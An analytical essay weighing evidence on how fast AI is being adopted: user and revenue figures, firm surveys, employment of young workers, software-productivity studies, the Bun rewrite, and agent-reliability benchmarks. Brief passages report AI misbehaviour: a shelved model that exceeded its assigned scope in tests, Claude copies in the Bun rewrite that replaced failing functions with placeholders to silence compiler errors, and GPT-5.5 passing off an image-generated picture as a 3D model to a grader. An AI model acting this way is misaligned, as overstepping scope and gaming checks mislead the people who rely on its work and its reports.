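A much-shared chart shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months. The 100 million is an estimate of monthly users by the bank UBS. The chart's comparison with other apps dates from February 2023, when Reuters reported that TikTok had taken nine months and Instagram two and a half years, according to Search Engine Journal's *Timeline Of ChatGPT Updates & Key Events* (2026).

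Narayanan and Kapoor call the chart perhaps the most misleading argument for rapid adoption. Instagram, Facebook and Twitter are not very useful until a user's friends join, so services like these usually start slowly. Spotify at first required an invitation, and Netflix began with a small catalogue and a subscription fee. Pokémon Go and Threads grew at least as fast as ChatGPT, and Threads later proved somewhat disappointing. Most importantly, two months is too short for people to change how they work. The users counted in the chart were mostly curious people trying something they had heard about. Even in May 2023, the Pew Research Center reported that only 14% of American adults had tried ChatGPT.

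Their next point has aged less well. They wrote that the curve bent sharply once the curious had signed up, with only about 200 million users a year later. But growth then sped up again. IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from a Chinese technology site, collects the weekly figures that OpenAI has announced:

| Date | Weekly users of ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million |
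| August 2024 | 200 million |
| February 2025 | 400 million |
| October 2025 | 800 million |
| August 2026 | over 1 billion |
| September to October 2026 | 1.2 billion |

The number of weekly users doubled three times in under two years, then grew by about half in the next year. Some slowing is inevitable when roughly one person in seven already uses the product. But growth was recently fast again. OpenAI said it had added 200 million weekly users in two months, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. All these figures come from OpenAI, and no outsider has audited them.

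The time taken to reach a billion users is a better comparison than the time taken to reach 100 million, because curiosity alone can't attract a billion users. ChatGPT got there in less than four years, under half the time Facebook took. Its figure also counts weekly users, which is a stricter measure than Facebook's monthly count. But only about 2.5 billion people were online when Facebook reached a billion users, compared with around 6 billion today, so Facebook had a much larger share of the people online.

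A weekly user of ChatGPT may do very little with it. A reader of the AI as Normal Technology newsletter pointed to an OpenAI report in which only about 30% of consumer use was related to work. About 8.5% of weekly users pay, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). That is still about 100 million customers, but most of the 1.2 billion weekly users could stop using ChatGPT without any noticeable effect on businesses.

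### What customers pay

Alexander suggests that the simplest measure of how much AI matters to people may be how much they will pay for it. Idle curiosity inflates revenue less than it inflates user counts, and revenue has grown very fast. Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing in November 2026 gave the public their first detailed view of its accounts.

| Figure | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
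| Anthropic, 2023 | $41 million | Annual accounts |
| Anthropic, 2024 | $386 million | Annual accounts |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | Annual accounts |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | Unaudited |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | Unaudited |
| Anthropic, run rate on 31 October 2026 | $81 billion a year | Projection from recent sales, unaudited |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | about $10 billion | Shown to investors and reported by the press, no published audit |

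The annual figures come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026). *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives the third-quarter figures and notes that the interim accounts are unaudited. Anthropic's revenue that quarter was about twelve times what it was a year earlier. The much-quoted $81 billion, from The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026), is a run rate, which assumes recent sales continue for a year, so customers have not yet paid that amount. For OpenAI, CNA's *OpenAI posts steep losses even as quarterly revenue rises to $10 billion* relays figures from documents seen by the Wall Street Journal.

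Part of this growth comes from existing customers using the models more. Anthropic reports a net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers from a year ago now spend roughly nine times as much in total. This is the best sign in the filings that firms are going beyond trials. But another reader of the newsletter pointed out that a bill can also rise because a model produces more text for the same request, so the amount of work done may not have grown ninefold.

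Spending on AI is also concentrated. Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, each spend at least $100,000 a year on its models. That shows wide adoption, but $100,000 is about what one office worker costs a company that may employ tens of thousands. Only about 250 customers spend $10 million or more. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms, probably including rival AI developers who train their own models on the answers of Anthropic's models.

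Prices could rise too. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue, so some of its customers may be paying less than it costs to serve them. This worry applies much less to Anthropic, which lost $567 million on $17 billion of sales and had made an operating profit the quarter before.

Together the two companies took in about $27 billion in the quarter. At that rate, their annual revenue would be just under 0.1% of world GDP, which was $118 trillion in 2025. Skeptics of fast AGI focus on this small share, because revenue could keep growing at a record pace for some time while most of the economy barely changed. But revenue could also become very large within a few years if it kept multiplying as it has since 2023, which is why people who expect fast AGI look at the growth rate.

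### Firms that use AI and firms that profit from it

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks and counts each firm once, regardless of size. It originally asked whether a firm used AI in producing goods or services. The share answering yes rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to just under 10% in August 2025. Later that year the bureau broadened the question to cover any business function, such as marketing or accounting, and the share rose to about 18%. Most of that jump came from the new wording, so joining the two series overstates how fast adoption grew.

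On the broadened question alone, the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures in the Minneapolis Fed's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026. At that rate, about six percentage points a year, half of firms would use AI in about 2031. New technologies usually spread faster midway through their adoption than at the start, so this could happen sooner. But a firm counts as a user even if only one employee uses AI for a small task, such as an accountant asking a chatbot about a spreadsheet.

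Large companies are further ahead. In *The state of AI in 2026*, which the consultancy McKinsey published in August, 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share reporting any effect of AI on earnings before interest and tax was flat at 37%.

This roughly matches the history of electric motors, which spread well before the gains appeared. But the finding has other possible explanations. Competition may pass the savings on to customers, so AI could be useful and leave profits unchanged. A firm also pays to install agents before it benefits from them. And the question measures only whether there was *any* effect, so it would miss a firm whose gain had grown from 1% to 5% of earnings. The flat 37% is evidence against a rapid transformation of large companies by mid-2026, but it is weak evidence about 2028.

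### Hours of use and reasoning models

The estimate of AI's share of work hours comes from an August 2024 survey. The share is far below the 40% of adults who used generative AI, because most of those adults used it rarely. If 40% of workers each used AI for one hour in a 40-hour week, AI would be involved in only 1% of all work hours. Based on the survey, AI had raised labour productivity by an estimated 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points.

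The same research found that generative AI had spread faster than the personal computer, which reached 20% of people in three years. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this comparison leaves out hours of use and price. Computers were expensive in the early 1980s, so anyone who bought one probably meant to use it, whereas a chatbot is free to try. The objection is fair, but a low price is also a reason to expect faster adoption. Alexander expects the hours of use to rise quickly, and a figure from August 2024 can't show whether they have.

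Almost a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning model (a slower, "thinking" model) in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used such models on any given day, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. These were the company's most capable models at the time, so this looked like a clear case of a capability that almost nobody had adopted.

But the figure of under 1% covers only users on the free plan. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who published it in August 2025, gave a share of 7% for ChatGPT Plus subscribers. After GPT-5 began choosing for users when to use a reasoning model, the shares rose within days to 7% and 24%. So a large part of the gap came from a menu that few people opened, and OpenAI closed much of it with one product release. A reader of the newsletter added that most everyday requests, such as how to fix a bike chain, don't need a reasoning model anyway.

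This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view of GPT-5 as a success of product work, but the delay lasted only about a year. Redesigning a menu is much easier than redesigning a hospital, so we can't infer from this example how long the harder changes will take.

### Young workers

If firms were reorganising work around AI, the effects should eventually appear in employment data. The best-known evidence is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford. It found that in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% relative to other workers after late 2022. The researchers used monthly records from ADP, a large American payroll company, and measured exposure by how much of an occupation's work AI could do. They controlled for anything that affected a whole firm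 at once, so as not to mistake a struggling company's job cuts for an effect of AI.

Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, puts the gap at 19%. The gap is a comparison with peers, so it doesn't mean that 19% of these young people lost their jobs. Firms can produce it by hiring fewer beginners while keeping their experienced staff. This is the cheapest way to adjust, because nobody has to be dismissed, and it may be an early sign of larger changes. A 19% gap in one age group is far less than the near-halt in hiring programmers in *AI 2027*, but it is a change in the same direction.

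Remote work could produce a similar pattern without AI. The jobs most exposed to AI are mostly done on a computer, and many can also be done from home. Experienced staff who work from home may have less time to train beginners, and a firm used to managing people remotely may hire abroad instead. Either would reduce junior hiring in the same occupations where the Stanford team finds the gap. In the original study, Brynjolfsson and his colleagues left out occupations suited to remote work and still found a decline. This counts against remote work as the whole explanation, although the remaining jobs are an unusual set to compare.

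The timing of the gap fits more than one explanation. Remote work spread in 2020 and the gap opened after late 2022, so AI seems the more likely cause of the two. However, technology companies hired unusually many people in 2021, and interest rates rose sharply in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. A correction after that boom would probably have hit beginners first. The evidence therefore makes some effect of AI on young workers plausible, though the size of the effect is uncertain. It does not support the idea that AI was already replacing workers across the economy in 2026.

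### Models held back in 2026

Developers slowed the release of several models in 2026, sooner than either side's original statement had led people to expect. In September, OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, and the public version refuses advanced requests about hacking. Later that month, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its assigned scope in internal tests. Google restricted early access to Gemini 4 Argon, and Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security.

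On the claim about the economy, these cases favour Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect safety concerns to slow adoption. OpenAI also had a commercial reason for caution, because a model that exceeds its instructions is a poor product. The delays weaken Alexander's picture of a technology that spreads as soon as someone types a question, because even the boldest user can't adopt a model that its developer withholds.

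These delays were only partial, however. OpenAI still released a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Terra, in October for routine work such as processing invoices, and ChatGPT gained its latest 200 million users while the company was restricting its strongest system. The delays also lasted only weeks or months, which is far too short to explain a transition that takes decades.

Holding a model back can favour the fast scenarios on the research claim, because a company may still use the model to build the next one, as OpenBrain does with Agent-2. According to Rijo, Anthropic warned investors in its amended filing that it "may imminently meet" its own policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. If that happens, the public figures for users, revenue and firms would show little of it.

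OpenAI's pauses were different because in September it also stopped training its most capable models and stopped using them with tools inside the company, which does slow research. But this resembles the ending of *AI 2027* in which a committee chooses to slow down, so it is better evidence that people can interrupt fast progress than that progress was slow to begin with.

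## Software development as a test of the bottleneck argument

Software is where faster tasks should be most likely to lead to faster results. AI models are more capable in programming than in any other profession, programmers adopted them very quickly, and few regulations stand in the way. But once code is written, a colleague usually has to review it, the team has to release it, and customers have to want it. Researchers have measured what happens at each stage.

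### How much code AI writes

Companies often report the share of their code that AI writes. Anthropic's Claude Code reportedly wrote about 90% of its own code. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, a June 2026 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology, reports that Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, put AI's share of the company's new code at 65% around the time Snap laid off about 1,000 people. The average is much lower. METR (2026) put Claude Code's share of commits (saved batches of changes) on GitHub, where many programmers keep their projects, at about 4% in February.

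The company figures are self-reported, and they measure AI's share of the code rather than the total amount. If AI writes 90% of the code, the company could be producing ten times as much as before, with people writing as much as they used to, or the same amount as before, with people writing a tenth of what they used to.

Even a tenfold rise in code might not achieve much. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2019 review in which developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time coding, depending on the study. If AI made coding instantaneous and changed nothing else, a developer at the low end of that range would get about 10% more done, and one at the high end would get about two and a half times as much done.

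### A company that tried to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told several hundred engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a batch of proposed changes that someone normally reviews before merging it into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

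The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, 2.09 times the monthly average in early 2025. But that increase includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, relative to coworkers whose use didn't change in the same months. They estimated that AI had raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level.

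In the main analysis by He and colleagues, output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and then kept rising. The size of the effect is uncertain because the developers chose when to start and how heavily to use AI. Two other methods, which compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

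The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so engineers probably didn't meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. These checks suggest that developers produced more code, but they don't measure its value.

Review became the bottleneck. The company's pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The company responded by automating much of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with comments from human reviewers fell from 39% to 21%.

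The merge rate barely changed, and developers did not have to undo a larger share of their changes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not against problems that build up slowly. The company had a lot of recent code and no limits on AI spending, which made it an unusually favourable case. In projects started before 2022, the gain was only about 12% and not statistically significant.

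### From code to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked the work of more than 100,000 GitHub developers through later stages of production. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. They used the earlier year because many developers who appeared not to use AI in the year of adoption may have been using it privately.

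The study covers three generations of tools. The first suggested code as the developer typed, the second edited files while the developer watched, and the third worked alone on a task and submitted a pull request. The table shows the estimated combined effect of adopting all three.

| What they counted | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
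| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with the economists' weak-link model, in which people limit the later stages. They infer from the shrinking gains that the elasticity of substitution between the output of one stage and the effort needed at the next is 0.25, lower than the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti used. Because the estimate comes from the shrinking gains, it is not separate evidence that people cause them to shrink. The calculation also holds human effort at the later stages fixed, but developers who spend less time writing code could spend more time reviewing it.

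The table may also overstate how much of the gain disappears. AI may write more lines of code than a person would for the same task, and a release with twice as many new features still counts as one release. A team that releases on the first of every month would show no gain in releases, however much it improved the product.

Demirer and colleagues therefore also looked at whether people used the new software. They tracked four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in some stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of them. A growing share of new apps don't reach even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them, and the data can't show which.

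Narayanan and Kapoor point out that consumer apps compete for a fairly fixed amount of attention, while businesses still have many processes that software could take over. The study misses the part of the market where they see the most room for growth, because it does not cover software that companies buy or build for their own use.

### Trials with and without AI

Developers who adopt AI may differ from those who don't. A randomised trial avoids this problem, and METR ran one from February to June 2025. It had 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks, according to the blogger Dubach, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers thought AI had made them 20% faster.

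This result is now mostly of historical interest because the tools have improved so much. It is still a good reason to distrust programmers' reports of their own speed.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Tasks took the original developers 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks from the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made it harder to keep people.

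The trial therefore tended to miss the people and tasks that AI helps most, and METR thinks its results are probably a lower bound on the speed-up from AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimated a 20% speed-up after adjusting for the missing tasks and developers, using assumptions chosen to favour AI.

That is still far below the 180% rise in commits. Part of the difference may be because the studies measured different things. METR timed single tasks, but a developer can now start an agent on one task and work on another while it runs. She might finish many more tasks in a week even if each one takes as long as before. Some participants said that working this way made it hard to record how long a task had taken.

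### Why software engineers still have jobs

In their June essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that software already disproves the idea that AI will cause mass layoffs once it becomes capable enough. New York added a question about automation to its mass-layoff notices in March 2025. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first full year, and none blamed automation. By late May 2026, one company, Nespresso, had blamed it for 46 of the state's roughly 25,000 layoffs. But companies may have reasons not to report automation, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that AI affects employment mostly through slower hiring.

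A study by Federal Reserve economists is better evidence. It found that employment of software engineers was still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. The study doesn't count people who left to work for themselves, so the true effect may be smaller.

The essay explains this with the "sandwich" of deciding, executing and delivering. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Demirer and colleagues as evidence, but compare an eightfold rise in lines of code with the 30% rise in releases. The eightfold rise came from the second generation of tools alone, which raised releases by only 20%, so the correct comparison supports their argument slightly better.

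They expect the other two layers to last even if AI writes code instantly and perfectly. Once AI can make a certain kind of decision cheaply for every company, companies have to compete on harder decisions that still need people. The other layer lasts because someone has to answer for software that customers rely on. Demand for software could even rise, since they see no limit to it, unlike the demand for food, and the amount of software in the world has already grown a millionfold.

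This explains well why engineers have kept their jobs so far, but it is less convincing as a prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor say the outer layers resist automation for reasons other than AI's limited abilities, yet one of the main reasons they give for careful checking is that today's AI is unreliable. At the company that He and colleagues studied, human review, a central part of the delivery layer, became much lighter in under a year.

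Employment is also an imperfect test of the bottleneck argument. A company could keep all its engineers and produce ten times as much software, which would be a very fast change. One reader of the essay also commented that companies that stop hiring beginners may in five years have too few experienced engineers to decide and deliver.

### Half a million lines in 11 days

The best counterexample to the claim that results come slowly is the rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Jarred Sumner created Bun in Zig, a language that leaves programmers to manage memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so had caused many crashes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving all 535,496 lines to Rust, a language that catches many such mistakes before the program runs. The work took 11 days in May 2026, with up to 64 copies of Claude running at once under Sumner's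 supervision. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. At list prices, the AI would have cost around $165,000.

Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each task, one copy of Claude wrote the code and at least two others looked for mistakes, seeing only the changes and not the first copy's reasoning. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the copies translated the code in about two days, but none of it worked yet. They spent most of the remaining time getting it to compile and pass Bun's tests.

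Sumner also had to correct the process. Some copies interfered with each other's work through the version-control system. Others removed compiler errors by replacing the faulty functions with placeholders, until he told the reviewing copies to reject these workarounds.

Few large tasks suit AI as well as this one did. The old code showed exactly what the new code should do, so hardly anything was left to decide. Bun also had a test suite that worked with either language and made more than a million separate checks. In Narayanan and Kapoor's terms, the job was almost pure execution, with much of the checking prepared in advance. A company building a new product has neither an old version to copy nor a complete set of tests.

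The results have held up fairly well. Sumner reports that the new version introduced 19 known bugs, all since fixed, and fixed 128 bugs from the old one. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, and he used a model that was not yet public, so he is not impartial. But outsiders can check that the program runs. Claude Code has used the new version since 17 June, and Willison (2026) found in July that it seemed to be running on millions of devices.

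Officially releasing the new version of Bun took longer than rewriting the code. On 19 July, more than nine weeks after Sumner merged the rewrite, Willison noted that it was still available only as a test release. This delay was short compared with the year of work that AI saved. Sumner also says the team would never have attempted the rewrite without AI, so comparing it with three engineers working for a year understates AI's effect.

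### A lasting bottleneck or a lag

If the gap between activity and results is a lag, it should shrink as people learn to use the tools and reorganise their work, but if it is a lasting bottleneck, it should remain.

In software production, the bottleneck looks more like a lag. Developers in the study by He and colleagues gained more the longer they used AI, and their company found a way around its shortage of reviewers within months. Newer tools also take over later stages, including preparing pull requests, which leaves fewer steps for people to slow down. These agents became widely available only in 2025, so teams have had little time to build their work around them. However, if thinner review lets faults accumulate, companies might have to bring human reviewers back.

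The limits on deciding what to build and finding people to use it seem likely to last longer. A better coding model doesn't give anyone more time to try new apps, and Bun avoided both limits because it already had users and a clear specification. But three months of app use is too short a period to show that either limit is permanent.

A lag of a few years would be much shorter than the decades Narayanan and Kapoor expect for the whole economy, but much longer than the few weeks it takes companies in *AI 2027* to nearly stop hiring programmers. Other professions will probably take longer than software because they have more regulation and fewer tasks that a computer can check. AI companies are the exception, because they can use new code in their own research without finding customers for it.

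## How reliable agents must be to replace workers

Jarred Sumner could leave dozens of AI agents to rewrite Bun partly because more than a million automatic checks would catch most of their mistakes. Few jobs have such checks, so an employer replacing a worker with an agent needs to know more than the agent's average score.

Even a low error rate adds up over a long job. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, but can't recover from a mistake, finishes a job of 100 steps only 37% of the time. Mistakes also differ in how much harm they do, from a typo in a memo to a wrong dose of medicine that can kill. And if a person has to check for mistakes, that takes up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

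### Time horizons and half-lives

METR's time horizon measures the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete, based on how long they take skilled people. METR times those people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has agents attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve showing how the success rate falls as the human time rises. A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%. In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, though the agent may take much less time than a person on such tasks.

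A simple model of these curves comes from Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* It assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, however far it has already got. Success then declines like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. If the agent has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. For a task of length t, the chance of success is (1/2)^(t/T₅₀), where T₅₀ is the 50% horizon. Setting this equal to a required success rate p gives the horizon at that rate:

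T(p) = T₅₀ × ln(1/p) / ln 2

The table applies the formula to a 12-hour horizon. It also shows how much later than the 50% horizon the stricter horizon would reach a given length, at the two growth rates METR has found.

| Success rate | Horizon, if the 50% horizon is 12 hours | Delay, if horizons double every 7 months | Delay, if they double every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.9 hours | 11 months | 7 months |
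| 90% | 1.8 hours | 19 months | 11 months |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 3.6 years | 2 years |
| 99.9% | 1 minute | 5.5 years | 3.1 years |

An agent that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person a day and a half of work can therefore be trusted to succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that take a person ten minutes. But the resulting delays are a few years, not decades, so the formula alone doesn't support the slowest forecasts.

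Ord thought the pattern suggested that long tasks consist of many steps and that failing any one of them means failing the whole task. Other tests partly support this. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), the same kind of decline fitted the results best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success dropped suddenly beyond a certain length. The steepest decline was in a task where one wrong edit spoiled every later step.

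*Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models and concluded that, as tasks get longer, success falls faster than independent errors would predict. One model scored 22% on long tasks when the prediction was 33%. But the models' average score fell only from 76% on short tasks to 51% on long ones. The same calculation predicts about 34% on long tasks for a model that scores 76% on short ones. So the averages suggest that many agents recover from some of their mistakes, or that the longer tasks were easier per step.

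### What METR's 80% figures mean

METR's measurements don't fit the formula well. On its old set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, whereas the formula predicts 93 minutes. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR estimated at least 16 hours at 50% and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%, whereas the formula predicts more than 5 hours. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that earlier models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, whereas the formula predicts about three times.

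*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the curve can't establish that an agent's failure rate falls as it gets further into a task, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. A falling rate is the obvious reading of the curve, and according to Zhao, Ord adopted it in 2026 and gave up the constant rate.

Suppose an agent has a half-life of 48 hours on the easy half of a set of tasks and 1 hour on the hard half. Even though the failure rate is constant within every task, the 50% horizon for the whole set is about 4.1 hours and the 80% horizon is about 43 minutes, a ratio of nearly six. The hard tasks cause early failures, while the easy ones keep the success rate up at long durations. On the easy tasks alone, the agent's 80% horizon is over 15 hours.

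Repeated runs can help distinguish the two explanations. If the failure rate within each task is constant, succeeding twice at a task is just as likely as succeeding once at an equally difficult task twice as long. If the rate falls over a task, succeeding twice at the short task is less likely than succeeding once at the long one. Zhao found no model in METR's data whose results clearly pointed to a falling rate. In an older release of the data, the results for five leading models pointed to a rising rate, but in the newer release this depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times. The analysis also assumes that long tasks are no harder per minute than short ones, which can't be confirmed from the data.

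For an employer, differences between tasks may matter more than the exact shape of the curve. A company that knew which tasks were easy for the agent could hand over only those, but without that knowledge it would have to plan for the worse figure.

METR warns that measurements of horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so it gives only a lower bound for Mythos Preview. In March 2026 it corrected its method, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. METR said in its original paper that it had too little data to measure horizons at success rates such as 95% with confidence. The ten-minute figure in the table above is therefore an extrapolation.

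METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. A computer can score all of them, the agent doesn't have to deal with other agents, and it has ample resources.

### Measuring reliability separately

An average of 80% could mean that an agent always succeeds at four tasks out of five, or that it succeeds at every task four times out of five. The first agent is far more useful, because a firm can learn which tasks to give it. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed ideas from aviation and nuclear engineering to measure such differences. Arvind Narayanan is one of the colleagues. They divide reliability into four dimensions, with twelve measures between them:

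- *Consistency* is whether an agent gets the same result, by similar steps and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task.
- *Robustness* is whether it still succeeds when someone rewords the request, a tool fails or a database changes its format.
- *Predictability* is whether its stated confidence shows when it is likely to be wrong.
- *Safety* is how often it breaks rules such as checking a customer's identity, and how much harm results.

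The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. One had 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web. The other simulated an airline's customer service, and the researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because the rest contained errors. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers then tested the agents with five rewordings of each request and with tools that failed a fifth of the time.

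Accuracy rose much more than reliability over the two years. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and hardly at all on the assistant tasks. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. They coped well with broken tools but less well with reworded requests. The newest models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation in customer service was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The agents' stated confidence became more accurate on average. But on the assistant tasks, it was no better than before at separating right answers from wrong ones, and in some of the newest models it was worse.

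These results don't mean that agents fail as often as they did two years ago, because Rabanser and colleagues designed the measures to be independent of accuracy. Their score for consistent results is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs on a task that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent always solves it or always fails it. If an agent improves from never solving a task to solving it four times in five, its score on that task falls from 1 to 0.36, though most users would prefer the improved agent. This may partly explain why small models were often as consistent as large ones. If accuracy on the same tasks approached 100%, consistency would have to rise too.

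The study also used only one way of turning each model into an agent and relied on a language model to judge safety. It is good evidence that reliability lagged behind accuracy up to mid-2026, but weaker evidence that better models won't close the gap.

### Paid freelance work

The Remote Labor Index tests whether agents can complete whole jobs that clients once paid for. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI, a data company, created it together (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). Its 240 projects come from 358 freelancers on Upwork and include product designs, animated advertisements and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Human judges compare the agent's work with the freelancer's, and the score is the percentage of projects in which the agent's work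 is at least as good.

The best agent scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. Scale AI's *The Remote Labor Index* reports that 46% of the failed submissions fell short of a professional standard and 36% were incomplete or malformed, with some failing in both ways. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that, less than eight months after the index launched, Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%.

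*The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports newer, higher scores that Anthropic published in November 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5.2. The new model scored 41.3%, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. So the best score has doubled about every three months since the benchmark's launch, though it can double only once more because the maximum is 100%.

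An agent's measured reliability can depend on who grades its work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opened and inspected the files as a client would. It agreed with human judges about earlier AI models, but it passed 18% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed only 6%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator. The picture was supposed to show a 3D model, but a judge had to open that model to see that it was crude and untextured.

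The index is also evidence against applying METR's time horizons to work in general. Agents did not succeed less often on jobs that take people longer, and may even have succeeded slightly more often. They could not do some jobs that take a professional little time, such as transcribing music, but finished in minutes some coding jobs that take people a long time. Ord's formula may therefore describe software tasks well but be a poor guide to the wider economy.

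Even a perfect score would not mean that agents could replace freelancers entirely. The index leaves out projects that involve talking to the client, and its tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*). Epoch AI tested agents on tasks closer to a whole job, taken from its own staff's regular work, including graphic design and planning research. The best models earned 65% of the available marks on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). This is not the share of tasks they finished, since a report can earn most of the marks and still be unfit to publish.

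### When an unreliable agent still pays

An agent can save money long before it is reliable, provided that somebody can find its failures cheaply. Suppose a person would do a task for H dollars, the agent costs a, and checking its work costs c. If the checker catches every failure and a person then redoes the task, the expected cost is a + c + (1 − p)H, where p is the agent's success rate. This is less than H when

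p > (a + c) / H

In the Remote Labor Index, H is $200 for the median project. The Center for AI Safety allowed most models to spend up to $50 on each project. Checking the work would add about $30 if it took a little under two hours at the freelancer's hourly pay. An agent that spent the full $50 would then save money if it succeeded more than 40% of the time. But Fable 5 had a limit of $150, and an agent that spent all of it would need a success rate of 90% to break even. So a score of 41% could mean a small saving or a large loss, depending on the agent's costs. These costs are falling, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a lower price than the previous version's.

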